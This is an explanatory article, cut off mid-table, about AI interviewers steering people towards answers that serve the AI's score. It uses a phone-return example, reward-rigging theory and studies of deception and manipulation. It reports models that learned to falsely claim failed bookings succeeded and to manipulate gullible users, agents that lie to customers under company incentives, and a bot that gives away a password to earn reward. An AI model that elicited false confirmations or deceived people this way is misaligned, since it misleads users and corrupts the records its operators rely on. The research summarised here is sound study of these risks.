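# When AI interviewers steer users into reporting convenient facts

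## AI interviewers and leading questions

An AI interviewer is an AI system that questions a person to obtain facts that someone will record or act on. Most now run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model reads the conversation so far and writes the next question to fit it, so two people who answer differently are asked different questions. An old-fashioned telephone menu, by contrast, can only choose between prerecorded messages.

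Whoever writes the questions can influence the answers, and an AI interviewer may also have a *stake* in them. Its instructions, its training reward or the score its operator keeps can make one answer better for it than another. A *convenient fact* is a claim that serves this stake if the person reports it, whether or not the claim is true. An interviewer with a stake could steer people towards convenient facts through its wording, its reactions to their replies and the summary it writes afterwards. The resulting record would look like the person's own account to anyone who read it later.

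### Where AI interviewers work

The best-documented use of AI interviewers is research. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists market research, public polling, social science and preference elicitation (finding out what people want), and gives lower cost and larger scale as the attraction. In its 15 studies, five AI interviewers questioned 450 people. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI interviewer" only for systems that talk aloud, and describes one that took people through a 123-question opinion survey in about half an hour. Typed interviews are at least as common. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a human or an AI interviewer in a chat window. The AI, a small model run on the researchers' own servers, asked more than twice as many questions per interview and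 drew out about 65 per cent more text.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, runs the largest published example of AI interviewing. Anthropic (2025) introduced its tool, Anthropic Interviewer, with 1,250 interviews of professionals about AI in their work. The tool drafts an interview plan from a research goal, and human researchers edit it. The tool then interviews people for 10 to 15 minutes each and helps analyse the transcripts. Anthropic next invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages, within one week of December 2025. The programme has continued since then, and Anthropic has a privacy notice for sessions completed after 23 March 2026.

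Psychiatry is at an earlier stage. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents hold free-form psychiatric interviews in Persian with 101 adult volunteers. A separate agent then drafted a report on possible diagnoses, which went to experts and not to the volunteers. Startups are exploring chatbots for intake, the first structured conversation between a patient and a clinician. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that health systems should test such tools on simulated patients first. In their pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o recovered 88 per cent of the background facts written into the simulated patients' histories, compared with 39 per cent for six clinicians. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the clinicians filled in their forms from memory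 while the model worked from a transcript.

Employers use AI interviewers too. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, reports that a growing number of firms rely on AI to screen applicants, including in first-round interviews. A customer service chatbot that asks what went wrong with an order and acts on the reply is also doing an interviewer's job, though hardly anyone would call it an interviewer.

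Police use of AI interviewers is mostly a proposal. Milne and May, two academics who study investigative interviewing, wrote in mid-2026 that chatbots could take initial accounts at scale and that live prompts could help officers ask witnesses open, non-leading questions. Sir Brian Leveson's 2025 review of the criminal courts in England and Wales had recommended more AI in policing, and the British government opened an AI centre for the police in June 2026. Milne and May want much more research before any of this is used with witnesses.

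### The returns agent

For example, a phone shop might have an AI agent handle returns. The agent is allowed to refund a cracked screen only if the phone arrived cracked. A customer writes that their screen is cracked and asks for a refund. The agent cannot examine the phone, so the refund depends on what the customer then says about when the crack appeared.

Suppose the shop scores the agent on customer satisfaction. People who get refunds tend to leave good ratings, so the convenient fact is "it arrived cracked". If the shop instead scores the agent on the cost of refunds, the convenient fact is "I dropped it", which lets the agent close the case without paying one. Both are ordinary measures, and neither depends on what happened to the phone.

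A convenient fact may well be true, since plenty of phones do arrive with cracked screens. The problem is *false confirmation*, which is when a person agrees to a claim that is untrue of them or of what they saw. For example, a customer who dropped their phone might agree that it arrived cracked, or a customer whose phone arrived cracked might agree that they must have dropped it.

### What makes a question leading

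A *leading question* supplies content the person has not mentioned, presupposes it, or signals which answer the interviewer wants. Researchers who study AI interviewers and those who study child witnesses use much the same definition. Ivey and colleagues count any question or remark that suggests a desired answer, embeds an assumption or steers the participant. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and untrained adults question children about a filmed event. They sort questions into five types, ranging from those that let the child give the account to those that suggest what the child should say. Here is each type as a question to the customer, who has so far mentioned only a crack.

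| Type | As a question about the screen | Advice for interviews with children |
|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | "Tell me what happened with the phone." | Use as much as possible; brings the longest and most accurate answers |
| Cued invitation | "You mentioned a crack. Tell me more about that." | Use often, to explore details the child has raised |
| Directive | "When did you first notice the crack?" | Use when open questions cannot get the detail |
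| Option-posing | "Was the screen cracked when you opened the box, or did it crack later?" | Limit; invites short answers and guesses |
| Suggestive | "So it arrived cracked, didn't it?" | Avoid; highest risk of a false answer |

These question types come from interviews with children in criminal cases, but the distinction also applies to adults seeking refunds because the types differ mainly in how much content the interviewer introduces. The invitations and the directive question mention only the crack, which the customer raised. The suggestive question introduces the item's arrival and asks the customer to agree. An agent scored on refund costs would have its own suggestive question, such as "It must have taken a knock at some point, then?"

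Option-posing questions are hard to classify as leading or neutral. Sun and colleagues class "Did he hit you?" as option-posing and "He hit you, didn't he?" as suggestive, but both introduce a blow that the child may never have mentioned. Whether an option-posing question is leading depends largely on which other answers it offers. "Was it cracked when you opened the box, or did it crack later?" offers two answers without favouring either, and adding "or are you not sure?" improves it further. "Was it cracked when you opened the box?" offers only the answer that suits an agent with a satisfaction score, so it is a leading question, though a milder one than "it arrived cracked, didn't it?"

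Closed questions can still be appropriate. The refund rule depends on when the crack appeared, and a customer invited to tell the whole story may cover the courier, the price and the ruined birthday without mentioning it, so the agent has to ask. Quantitative surveys consist largely of closed questions because researchers want to count the replies. Tirumala and colleagues mention an AI interviewer that, when a respondent says only "Liberal", can ask whether that means "Somewhat Liberal" or "Very Liberal". This question narrows the choice, but only to options that fit what the respondent has already said. Guven and colleagues opened each part of their interview with a yes-or-no question to find out whether the student had a relevant experience to describe, then moved to open questions.

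Psychiatric interviewers sometimes have a duty to ask direct questions. Shi and colleagues, citing research on patients, designed their simulated patients not to mention self-harm unless the interviewer asked about it directly and with care. An interviewer who relied on open questions might hear nothing about self-harm and conclude that there was none. A closed question is therefore justified when open ones have failed to produce a detail needed for the record, provided its options cover the real possibilities.

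An interview can also be one-sided without any leading questions. Suppose the customer has mentioned both a dented parcel and a cycling trip. "You mentioned the parcel was dented. Tell me more about that" is a good example of a cued invitation, and so is the same request about the trip. An agent that always asks about the dent and never about the trip will collect a one-sided story, and counting the leading questions in its transcripts won't reveal the problem.

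### Steering without intent

An interview steers when it makes an answer more likely than the facts warrant, whether or not anyone intends it to. Milne and May cite John Baldwin's 1992 study of more than 600 police interviews with suspects in England and Wales, in which officers routinely started from an assumption and tried to confirm it. Many of those officers presumably thought they were finding out what had happened.

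Language models can make the same mistake. The interviewer in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024), for example, praised people's answers although it was instructed to take no position on them. An AI returns agent might write "oh no, did it arrive like that?" even if it isn't being scored, simply because its training text contains a lot of sympathetic customer service.

The plan of an interview can also bias answers. In the 81,000 interviews, the interviewer asked people about their hopes for AI before their concerns, and Anthropic acknowledges that this order, together with a sample of active Claude users, may have led people to dwell on the positive. In the earlier study, Anthropic had also put its hypotheses about each group of participants into the tool's instructions. The model could learn from these what its operators expected to hear, but a hypothesis is not in itself a stake, because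 confirming it doesn't necessarily benefit the agent. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in positive answers because it sells the technology under discussion. That interest would become a stake for the interviewer only if it were built into the agent's instructions, reward or score.

### From stake to record

Where there is a stake, it has to pass through several links before it does any harm, and the first is the choice of question. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, show how a score can govern that choice. Their interviewer looks for the questions that maximise the expected value of

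U = αC − βL + γE

where C measures how well the replies cover the planned topics, L is the burden on the person, E measures coverage of relevant themes that the plan did not foresee, and the Greek letters are weights. Every couple of turns the system simulates several ways the conversation might go, the person's replies included, and recommends the line of questioning with the highest estimated gain. The formula covers wording as well as topic, since both affect what people say. No term in it rewards a particular fact, although someone with plenty to say earns the system more than someone with nothing to report. Add a term for "the customer says it arrived cracked", and the same search would favour whatever phrasing seemed likeliest to bring that reply.

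Whether the customer then goes along with the suggestion depends on their memory of the event, their suggestibility (a person's tendency to accept what an interviewer suggests) and how hard the agent pushes. Finally, the agent writes the record. "Yeah, I guess it could have been like that" becomes "customer confirms item arrived damaged", and whoever audits refunds reads the note, not the chat. An AI may be more likely than a person to record a definite answer. In the psychiatric intake pilot, the clinicians marked half of the items on their forms as unclear or not addressed, while GPT-4o did so for 22 per cent.

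### Three claims that need different evidence

This kind of steering involves three claims: that an AI can lead people, that AI interviewers ask leading questions, and that they do so because the answer benefits them. Each could be true without the others, but people who worry about steering tend to treat them as one.

Testing whether an AI can lead people into false reports takes an experiment on people in which the designers know the truth, vary the AI's wording at random and count the false reports. If the designers script the AI to mislead, a positive result doesn't show whether any interviewer in actual use behaves that way. Milne and May say their unfinished research suggests that exposure to AI systems that validate and elaborate on people's accounts can make recall markedly less accurate.

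Researchers can check whether AI interviewers ask leading questions by studying transcripts. They need a fair sample of interviews, a definition of a leading question that different coders apply in the same way and, ideally, human interviewers doing the same task for comparison. The coders do not need to know whether a user's claim is true, such as whether a phone arrived cracked. Guven and colleagues told both their human and AI interviewers to avoid leading questions, which is good practice, but only the transcripts could show whether either group followed that instruction.

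It is harder to establish whether an AI interviewer asks leading questions because it benefits from the answers. A transcript full of "it arrived cracked, didn't it?" is equally consistent with an agent trying to raise its satisfaction score and one that is agreeable to everyone. An auditor can test this by keeping the same model, customers and phones, switching the score from satisfaction to refund costs, and checking whether the questions change to "you dropped it, didn't you?" If the questions lean the same way under both scores, the score does not explain why they are leading.

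The customer also wants the refund, which complicates all this. A customer who falsely says "it arrived cracked" may be lying without any encouragement from the agent. But falsely saying "I dropped it" loses the customer money, so unless they misremembered, it is hard to see what besides the questioning would lead them to say it.

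## Why a stake in the answer can make an agent steer

Suppose a bot decides who may enter the private part of an online forum. Its operator rewards it for admitting people who have the right to be there, and counts anyone who can type the password as having that right. If the bot can only check passwords, or send one fixed message asking for them, it has no way to change who knows the password. If it can write any message, it can earn more reward by telling every user the password, asking them for it and letting them all in.

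*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) cites this example, which is Stuart Armstrong's, as a case of an algorithm with a motive to give a password away while nominally asking for it. The convenient fact is that the user knows the password. The bot's message contains the answer, so it is about as leading as a question can be. The bot cheated without being told to, because the operator rewarded it for a reply from the user that it could supply itself.

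The operator picked a bad measure and should have rewarded the bot for admitting authorised people, but whoever runs an interviewer seldom has a better measure available. The phone shop, for example, would have little need for the interview if it had another way to find out when the crack appeared.

### Choosing the answer by choosing whom to ask

Armstrong and colleagues write about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. A *reward function* is the rule that assigns the reward. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so designers often let the program learn one from people. If the program is already pursuing reward while it learns, what people tell it affects how much reward it can get, which gives it a reason to influence what they say.

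Their running example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. That parent's answer determines the career, and banking brings a reward of 10 while medicine brings a reward of 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", a child who wants the highest reward will ask the mother, and so picks the career by picking the parent. The child has misled no one and has not changed what either parent would say.

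The definitions need a little notation. Call everything the agent has done and observed its history, *h*, and call its rule for choosing actions its policy, π. Once the history is complete, the learning process gives each possible reward function a probability. Let E(*h*) be the average of those reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The process is *riggable* if the expected result

Σ P(*h* | π) · E(*h*), summed over all possible histories,

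changes with π. For the child, the policy "ask the mother" makes this sum equal to the banker's reward function, and "ask the father" makes it equal to the doctor's.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function, R, depends only on the environment, μ, meaning the facts that hold whatever the agent does. The history then serves purely as evidence about which environment the agent is in:

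P(R | *h*) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | *h*), summed over all possible environments.

The agent's actions do not appear in P(R | μ), so the agent can discover the right answer but cannot change it. Whether the child's question is riggable depends on what the child expects of the parents.

| What the child expects | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | Kind of process |
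|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but could equally well say either career | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | Not riggable, but still open to influence |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

When the parents answer independently, the child cannot shift the average, but in every family where they disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program. A coin toss decides whether the program will play white or black, and it earns its reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the program may swap the rewards, so that it earns its reward when the other side wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is 50 per cent either way, but a program that makes the swap can earn its reward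 by losing, which is much easier. Likewise, an interviewer could keep the overall share of "it arrived cracked" answers correct and still change which customers give them.

When a process is riggable, the agent may even accept a loss to get the answer it wants. If the child loses 1 for asking the mother, whatever the career, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 available from the father's answer. Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid with the two parents, some money worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother and back before collecting the money, because her answer did not count until she gave it. It ended with 9.5, when going straight to the money could have brought 9.9. When both parents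 were certain to say "doctor", the agent asked neither. Until a parent answered, the money counted for half its value, so the agent collected it for a nominal reward of 4.9. Its correct reward was −0.1, because the money was worth nothing to a doctor.

A returns agent could make the same two moves without asking a leading question. It could ask about the delivery when the customer is clearly going to say the phone arrived cracked, just to get that statement into the chat, and avoid the subject when the customer would probably say otherwise.

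All this concerns an agent that is learning what it should be rewarded for. A returns agent is trying to establish something else, namely when a screen cracked, and its reward is not in doubt. Applying the argument to ordinary facts is therefore an inference, which Armstrong and colleagues do not make. It seems a fair one. The definitions need only a process that turns questions and replies into a result, and the incentive to rig it needs only a payoff that depends on the result. The date of the crack is outside the agent's control, but the customer's account of it is not. (The 2020 paper also proposes a remedy, which bases the reward on the answer the agent would have received had it not interfered; see "Designing interviews that steer less".)

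### What a leading question is worth

Some invented numbers show how the incentive works in the phone shop. Say that 40 per cent of the customers who report a cracked screen received the phone in that state. When the agent asks a neutral question, 90 per cent of those customers say that it arrived cracked, and so do 5 per cent of the others, through error or dishonesty. When the agent asks "So it arrived cracked, didn't it?", the figures are 97 per cent and 30 per cent. For every 1,000 customers, that gives:

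| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived cracked, customer says yes | 360 | 388 |
| Arrived cracked, customer says no | 40 | 12 |
| Did not arrive cracked, customer says yes (false confirmation) | 30 | 180 |
| Did not arrive cracked, customer says no | 570 | 420 |
| "Yes" answers | 39% | 56.8% |
| Correct records | 93% | 80.8% |
| Information about the truth, per customer | 0.61 bits | 0.38 bits |

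The last row measures how much a reply reduces uncertainty about the phone. The shop starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty per customer, slightly less than the one bit in a fair coin toss, because 40 per cent is not quite half. A perfectly reliable reply would remove all of it. A reply to the neutral question removes almost two thirds, and a reply to the leading question removes well under half.

If the shop pays the agent £1 for every "yes", the agent earns £390 with the neutral question and £568 with the leading question. If the shop pays £1 for every correct record instead, the agent earns £930 with the neutral question and £808 with the leading one. Most real incentives are mixtures. If the shop pays £1 for each correct record plus a bonus for each "yes", the leading question earns the agent more once the bonus passes about 69p. An agent can therefore have a strong financial interest in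 accuracy and still earn more by asking the leading question.

The leading question recovers 28 true reports that the neutral question misses, perhaps from customers who were unsure or didn't want to make a fuss, but it also adds 150 false confirmations. If more than about 78 per cent of the phones had arrived cracked, the leading question would produce more correct records than the neutral one, because "yes" would usually be right. At 90 per cent, it would raise correct records from 90.5 to 94.3 per cent while still lowering the information from 0.24 to 0.20 bits. So even paying for accuracy does not always reward neutral questions, and the shop could only pay for accuracy on phones whose history it knew.

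The shop's record is riggable because the shop counts every "yes" as true. A reader of the chats who knew which question the agent asked and how customers respond to each would give a "yes" a 92 per cent chance of being true after the neutral question, but only 68 per cent after the leading one. A "no" would become more trustworthy, rising from 93 to 97 per cent, because the customer has resisted a push. Averaged over all replies, the reader's estimate of the chance that the true answer is "yes" stays at 40 per cent whichever question the agent asks. Armstrong and colleagues prove that no action can shift the expected result of a process that is not riggable. An agent therefore gains from leading questions only if whoever rewards it ignores how the question was worded.

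### Training on user feedback

Language models do not work through calculations like these, so the argument so far shows only that an incentive exists. A stake could affect a model's behaviour in two ways. Training can make rewarded behaviour more likely, even if nothing in the model represents the reward. A goal in the instructions can also influence a model that has had no special training.

The fullest demonstration of the training route is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. The model talked with simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it towards the replies that earned a thumbs-up and away from the others, then repeated the cycle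 until the ratings stopped improving. The conversations covered therapy-like talk, help with bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics. At first every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win a good rating from them. The model picked up such behaviour within a few rounds and took it further as training went on.

The booking conversations are the closest to a returns desk. The model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give a poor rating if the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it ignored the failure and asked the user for more details, and sometimes it tried to discourage the user from travelling with a question such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" This is a leading question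 because it signals which answer is wanted, and the model learned to ask it because of the ratings. However, the user's reply is a decision about a trip rather than a report of something that happened.

Williams and colleagues then simulated therapy-like conversations in which as few as 2 per cent of users were gameable, rather than all of them. Background descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful plans in these users and to behave properly with everyone else. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so apparently it can use any cue that correlates with good ratings. A returns agent trained this way might ask leading questions only of customers who sound unsure of themselves, and an auditor reading a random sample of its chats might find almost nothing wrong.

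Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it became more likely to talk users out of travelling. Evidently, a ban on false statements can push a model towards suggestion, which is much harder to catch. Adding ordinary safety training data made little difference to the therapy-like conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the harmful models.

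These experiments show that a reward from users can produce steering, but not how often it does. The users were simulated, and the researchers designed the conversations so that bad behaviour would be rewarded. Larger models of the same period, with up to 27 billion parameters, became more harmful under the same training. The experiments don't show whether the much stronger models of 2026 would too, and some newer evidence suggests they might not. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a few open models on rewards that favoured the company did not significantly increase their lying to customers. The fine-tuning was light, so heavier training might have had more effect.

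### Putting the goal in the instructions

Most operators write instructions for a model that someone else trained, so the more pressing issue for them is how a model behaves when its instructions give it a stake in the answer.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as assistants to a simulated user who wanted advice or support, in 1,000 four-turn scenarios. GPT-4o played the user and also judged the conversations, scoring each from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative tactics and rating how well the user kept an independent judgement. The researchers then added a goal to the instructions of two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, such as steering the user towards a particular option, prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent.

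The added goal changed DeepSeek's tactics. Its score for fostering dependency rose by 0.70 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36, and the simulated users resisted less. But its score for fabricating information fell by 0.47, so an auditor who looked only for made-up facts would have concluded that the goal had improved its behaviour. The same kind of goal barely changed how well the users resisted GPT-5.4, although a few of the model's tactics shifted.

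The rise in dependency is weaker evidence than it looks, because making the user dependent was one of the goals the researchers had added, so DeepSeek was partly following instructions. The results were perhaps more interesting when the researchers asked it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. Dependency fell by 1.41 points and emotional blackmail by 1.03, which were larger changes than the increases caused by the added goal. This means a good deal of the manipulation was present before anyone added a goal.

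*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* studies a setting closer to the returns desk. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, has 112 customer service cases, including refunds, security deposits, insurance claims and debt collection. In 64 of them, the customer is entitled to what they ask for. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. The researchers score only the conversations in which it answered correctly, so that they don't mistake ignorance for lying. The model then deals with a simulated customer under private instructions that give the company's financial interest without mentioning lying. For comparison, the researchers also ran every case with an explicit instruction to deceive. They tested 18 models, five of which appear here. The ranges cover customers who began with low, medium and high trust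 in the agent.

| Model | Lied when given only an incentive | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–16% | 86–88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47–50% | 94–98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52–54% | 86–87% |

An incentive alone made DeepSeek-V4-Pro lie in about half of cases, and the average across all 18 models was about a quarter. GPT-5.5 never lied, even when told to. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually lied when told to but rarely did so otherwise, so testing whether a model can deceive would be a poor way to predict whether a stake will make it do so. The customer's initial trust hardly affected how often models lied, but it strongly affected whether the lies worked. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18 per cent of incentive-driven lies succeeded with distrustful customers and 58 per cent with trusting ones. The customers were simulated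 and followed a designed rule, so real ones may be harder or easier to fool.

KnownLieBench results don't show that an agent built on GPT-5.5 would never steer, because the benchmark counts a lie only when the judge can quote a false claim that the agent made. An agent that asks "It must have taken a knock at some point, then?" claims very little. If the customer gives in and says "I suppose so", the customer has made the false statement, and the benchmark would probably miss the steering.

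In KnownLieBench, too, the agent's incentives conflict with the customer's interests. A model that has learned to protect customers from companies should do well on it. An agent scored on customer satisfaction faces a different pressure, because a refund would please the customer and raise the agent's score, and the shop is absent from the conversation. A model might refuse to cheat a customer but still steer one into reporting a crack that would justify the refund. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulated users similarly rewarded agreement, and the model agreed with them.

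### Getting the other person to say it

Persuasion, deception and eliciting a false report are easy to confuse because in each an AI agent influences a person. Persuasion changes what someone believes or chooses, and can rely entirely on true statements. Deception gives someone a false belief, usually by stating something false. When an agent elicits a false report, the person states the falsehood, and the agent may only have asked a question.

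An interviewer can steer a person into reporting something the person doesn't believe. A customer who wants the chat to end may type "yes, that's right" without having changed their mind. Measuring the customer's beliefs before and after the chat would show no change, but the refund log would now contain a false statement. Studies of persuasion could therefore miss some of the harm an interviewer does.

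They could also exaggerate it. A chatbot that recommends an investment may well know more about investments than the user does, so it makes sense for the user to be open to persuasion. But the customer knows more than the chatbot about what happened to the phone. People probably resist suggestions about their own recent experience better than suggestions about matters they have never considered, at least while the memory is fresh. Large effects on opinions and choices therefore do not necessarily imply large numbers of false confirmations.

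In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions with an AI agent, either about money or about emotional problems such as conflicts with others. Some of the agents had a hidden objective to move the person towards a harmful option. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases with such an agent and in 12.8 per cent with a neutral one. Agents that were also given established psychological tactics did no better (41.5 per cent), so an operator who gives an agent a stake doesn't also need to give it tactics. People rarely noticed. In those scenarios, 86.4 per cent found the agent with the hidden objective helpful, compared with 87.1 per cent for the neutral agent.

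*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured beliefs instead of choices. In the study, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States talked to GPT-4o about everyday matters, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with personal data. In some conditions the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful or benign. People rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then ran existing tools for detecting manipulation on the transcripts, but the tools barely predicted how far a person's beliefs had moved. Only an overall rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change, with a correlation of 0.14. If the same holds for interviews, the number of leading questions in a transcript may be a poor guide to the number of false answers they produced.

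Some studies concern facts about the person or about something they saw. In a trial with 502 people, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, found that chatbots designed to gather personal information obtained more of it than ordinary chatbots, but they measured how much people disclosed, not how much of it was false. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) found that a chatbot asking witnesses misleading questions produced false memories in 36.4 per cent of responses, compared with 21.6 per cent when a survey asked misleading questions. However, the researchers had set the chatbot up to mislead, so it had no stake in the answers and no choice about whether to ask leading questions.

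### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given an AI interviewer a stake in a factual answer, let it choose its own questions, and counted the false confirmations it got from real people. The experiments that gave an agent a stake and let it choose its tactics used simulated users, or measured beliefs and choices rather than false confirmations. The one experiment that counted false memories in real witnesses used an interviewer with no stake in the answer.

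A stake in the answer makes leading questions useful to an agent, some models change their tactics when they have a stake, and people sometimes accept what a chatbot suggests. How much this matters depends on whether these effects combine. It would be odd if they never did, but the evidence for each comes from a different setting, and any link between them could fail. The models that resisted incentives best in 2026 might ask neutral questions. A model that does respond to a stake might lie or plead instead of asking leading questions. Simulated users are also doubtful stand-ins for interviewees, because they have no memory of a real event to defend. Whether a simulated customer will say "it arrived cracked" depends on the model that plays it and the description the researchers wrote.

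The experiment would not be very hard to run. Researchers could record the condition of some phones, lend them to people, and have an agent interview those people about the damage a few days later. They would tell the agent only how its operator would score it. The refund could be imaginary and the participants' payment fixed, so that they would have no financial reason to lie. Ethical concerns should also be minor, since a false report about a borrowed phone harms nobody.

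A single score would not be enough, though, because models look for confirmation even when they have no stake in the answer. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models a classic puzzle from psychology. The model sees three numbers that obey a hidden rule and tries to work out the rule by proposing other triples and learning whether each one fits. The models often proposed triples that would confirm their current guess when they should have tried to disprove it. Instructions meant to counter the habit raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 per cent. A returns agent with the same habit might read that a parcel was dented, settle on damage in transit, and ask only questions that would confirm it. The experiment on the returns agent would therefore have to be run under both of the shop's scores, satisfaction and refund costs (see "How to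 audit an AI interviewer for steering").

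## The questions AI interviewers ask when they have no stake

Suppose the phone shop scores its returns agent on customer satisfaction and then finds leading questions in a tenth of the agent's chats. The scoring may have caused them, but the shop can't tell unless it knows how often the agent asks leading questions without it.

Most of the published evidence on how AI interviewers word their questions comes from interviews in which no particular answer would benefit the model. Researchers wanted people's views on politics, work or study, and often told the model to stay neutral. There is less evidence on leading questions than the number of studies suggests, because most of the researchers instead measured something close to them, such as closed questions or praise.

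### GPT-4 Turbo and the students

*AI Conversational Interviewing*, an early study from 2024, compared GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, with students on a survey methods course. The students heard a ten-minute talk on how to interview, then questioned one another about politics and democracy. The model used the same 14 questions. The guidelines told interviewers not to suggest or judge answers. Two research assistants checked every interviewer turn against those guidelines in five interviews led by the model and six led by students.

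The AI interviews averaged 72 breaches each and the student interviews 64, so the counting was evidently strict. The averages are close, but the model and the students tended to break different rules.

| Rule | Model's share of the breaches | Students' share |
|---|---|---|
| Restate answers to check that you understood them | 6% | 94% |
| Follow up surprising or unclear answers | 88% | 12% |
| Don't judge answers | 67% | 33% |
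| Don't suggest answers | 25% | 75% |

The model's judgements were mostly praise, such as "Your definition of politics is quite insightful". The percentages in the table are shares of the breaches, not rates per question, so the last two rows don't show that AI interviewers flatter people and human interviewers lead them. Suppose the students had suggested an answer in 75 of 1,000 questions and the model in 25 of 200. The students would account for 75 per cent of the suggestions, as in the table, but the model would have made them more often, in 12.5 per cent of its questions against the students' 7.5 per cent. The shares also don't show whether a breach was common. The model would have about 67 per cent of the judgements whether it had made two out of three or 200 out of 300.

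The model was sometimes suggestive. A student who watched one of the AI interviews said that the model did not seem neutral and "even adds points to the argument". Its restatements could also add to what respondents had said. In an exchange that the researchers reproduce as an example of active listening, a respondent says that Western democracy is less corrupt than other countries and mentions the recent election in Russia. The model's summary refers to "less transparent elections elsewhere". That is a fair guess at what the respondent meant, but they had not mentioned transparency.

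The researchers were surprised that the model did poorly on follow-up questions, because it had asked them properly in earlier tests. They took this as a reminder that small changes to a prompt can have side effects, which is a good reason not to treat any of these figures as a fixed property of a model.

### ChatGPT and the children

Sun and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2023, with 78 children aged 6 to 8. Each child watched a video, at most 90 seconds long, of a man and a child talking and taking photographs. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) questioned 40 of the children through an assistant, who read its questions aloud and typed in their replies. University students with no interview training questioned the other 38. Neither the model nor the students had seen the video, and both had instructions to always try to use open questions. Two coders sorted the questions into six types.

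| Type of question | ChatGPT | Untrained adults |
|---|---|---|
| Open ("Tell me about his hat") | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Directive ("What did they photograph?") | 29.0% | 21.4% |
| Closed ("Did he wear a hat?") | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Too long, with several questions at once | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Repeated | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| Unrelated to the video | 0.5% | 9.3% |

Sun and colleagues count the first two types as recommended. These made up about the same share of questions in the average ChatGPT interview (29 per cent) as in the average human one (27 per cent). Only one of ChatGPT's 435 questions was open, despite its instructions.

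The children gave ChatGPT an average of 2.05 false details per interview and gave the adult interviewers 3.45. ChatGPT elicited fewer mainly because it asked fewer than half as many questions (about 11 per interview, against 23), as the amount of false information per question did not differ significantly. Asking fewer questions was still an advantage, since the children gave ChatGPT about as many distinct correct details as they gave the adults.

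The recommended questions here drew more correct details on average than the other questions (1.58 against 0.97), but also more false ones (0.18 against 0.12), so about a tenth of the details were false either way. The error rates may have been similar because the children had just watched the video and had little need to guess.

The experiment cannot show how often ChatGPT led the children. The coding scheme groups suggestive questions with closed ones, so "Did he wear a hat?" and "He was wearing a hat, wasn't he?" count the same. The instructions also mentioned that the game might have involved conversation and photographs, so an interviewer who asked "Did he take a photo?" could have got the idea from the researchers rather than from the child.

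### SparkMe's score for leading questions

The most direct measurement comes from Anugraha and colleagues, who compared their SparkMe system with MimiTalk, an AI interviewer in which one model asks the questions and another supervises. Each system interviewed 35 professionals about AI in their work. The researchers define a leading question as one that introduces new content, embeds a presupposition or evaluates the person's reply. They then had a language model trained to grade text against written criteria score the questions on this scale:

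| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Strongly leading: the question suggests a specific answer, and the reply raises doubt about whether it reflects the person's own experience |
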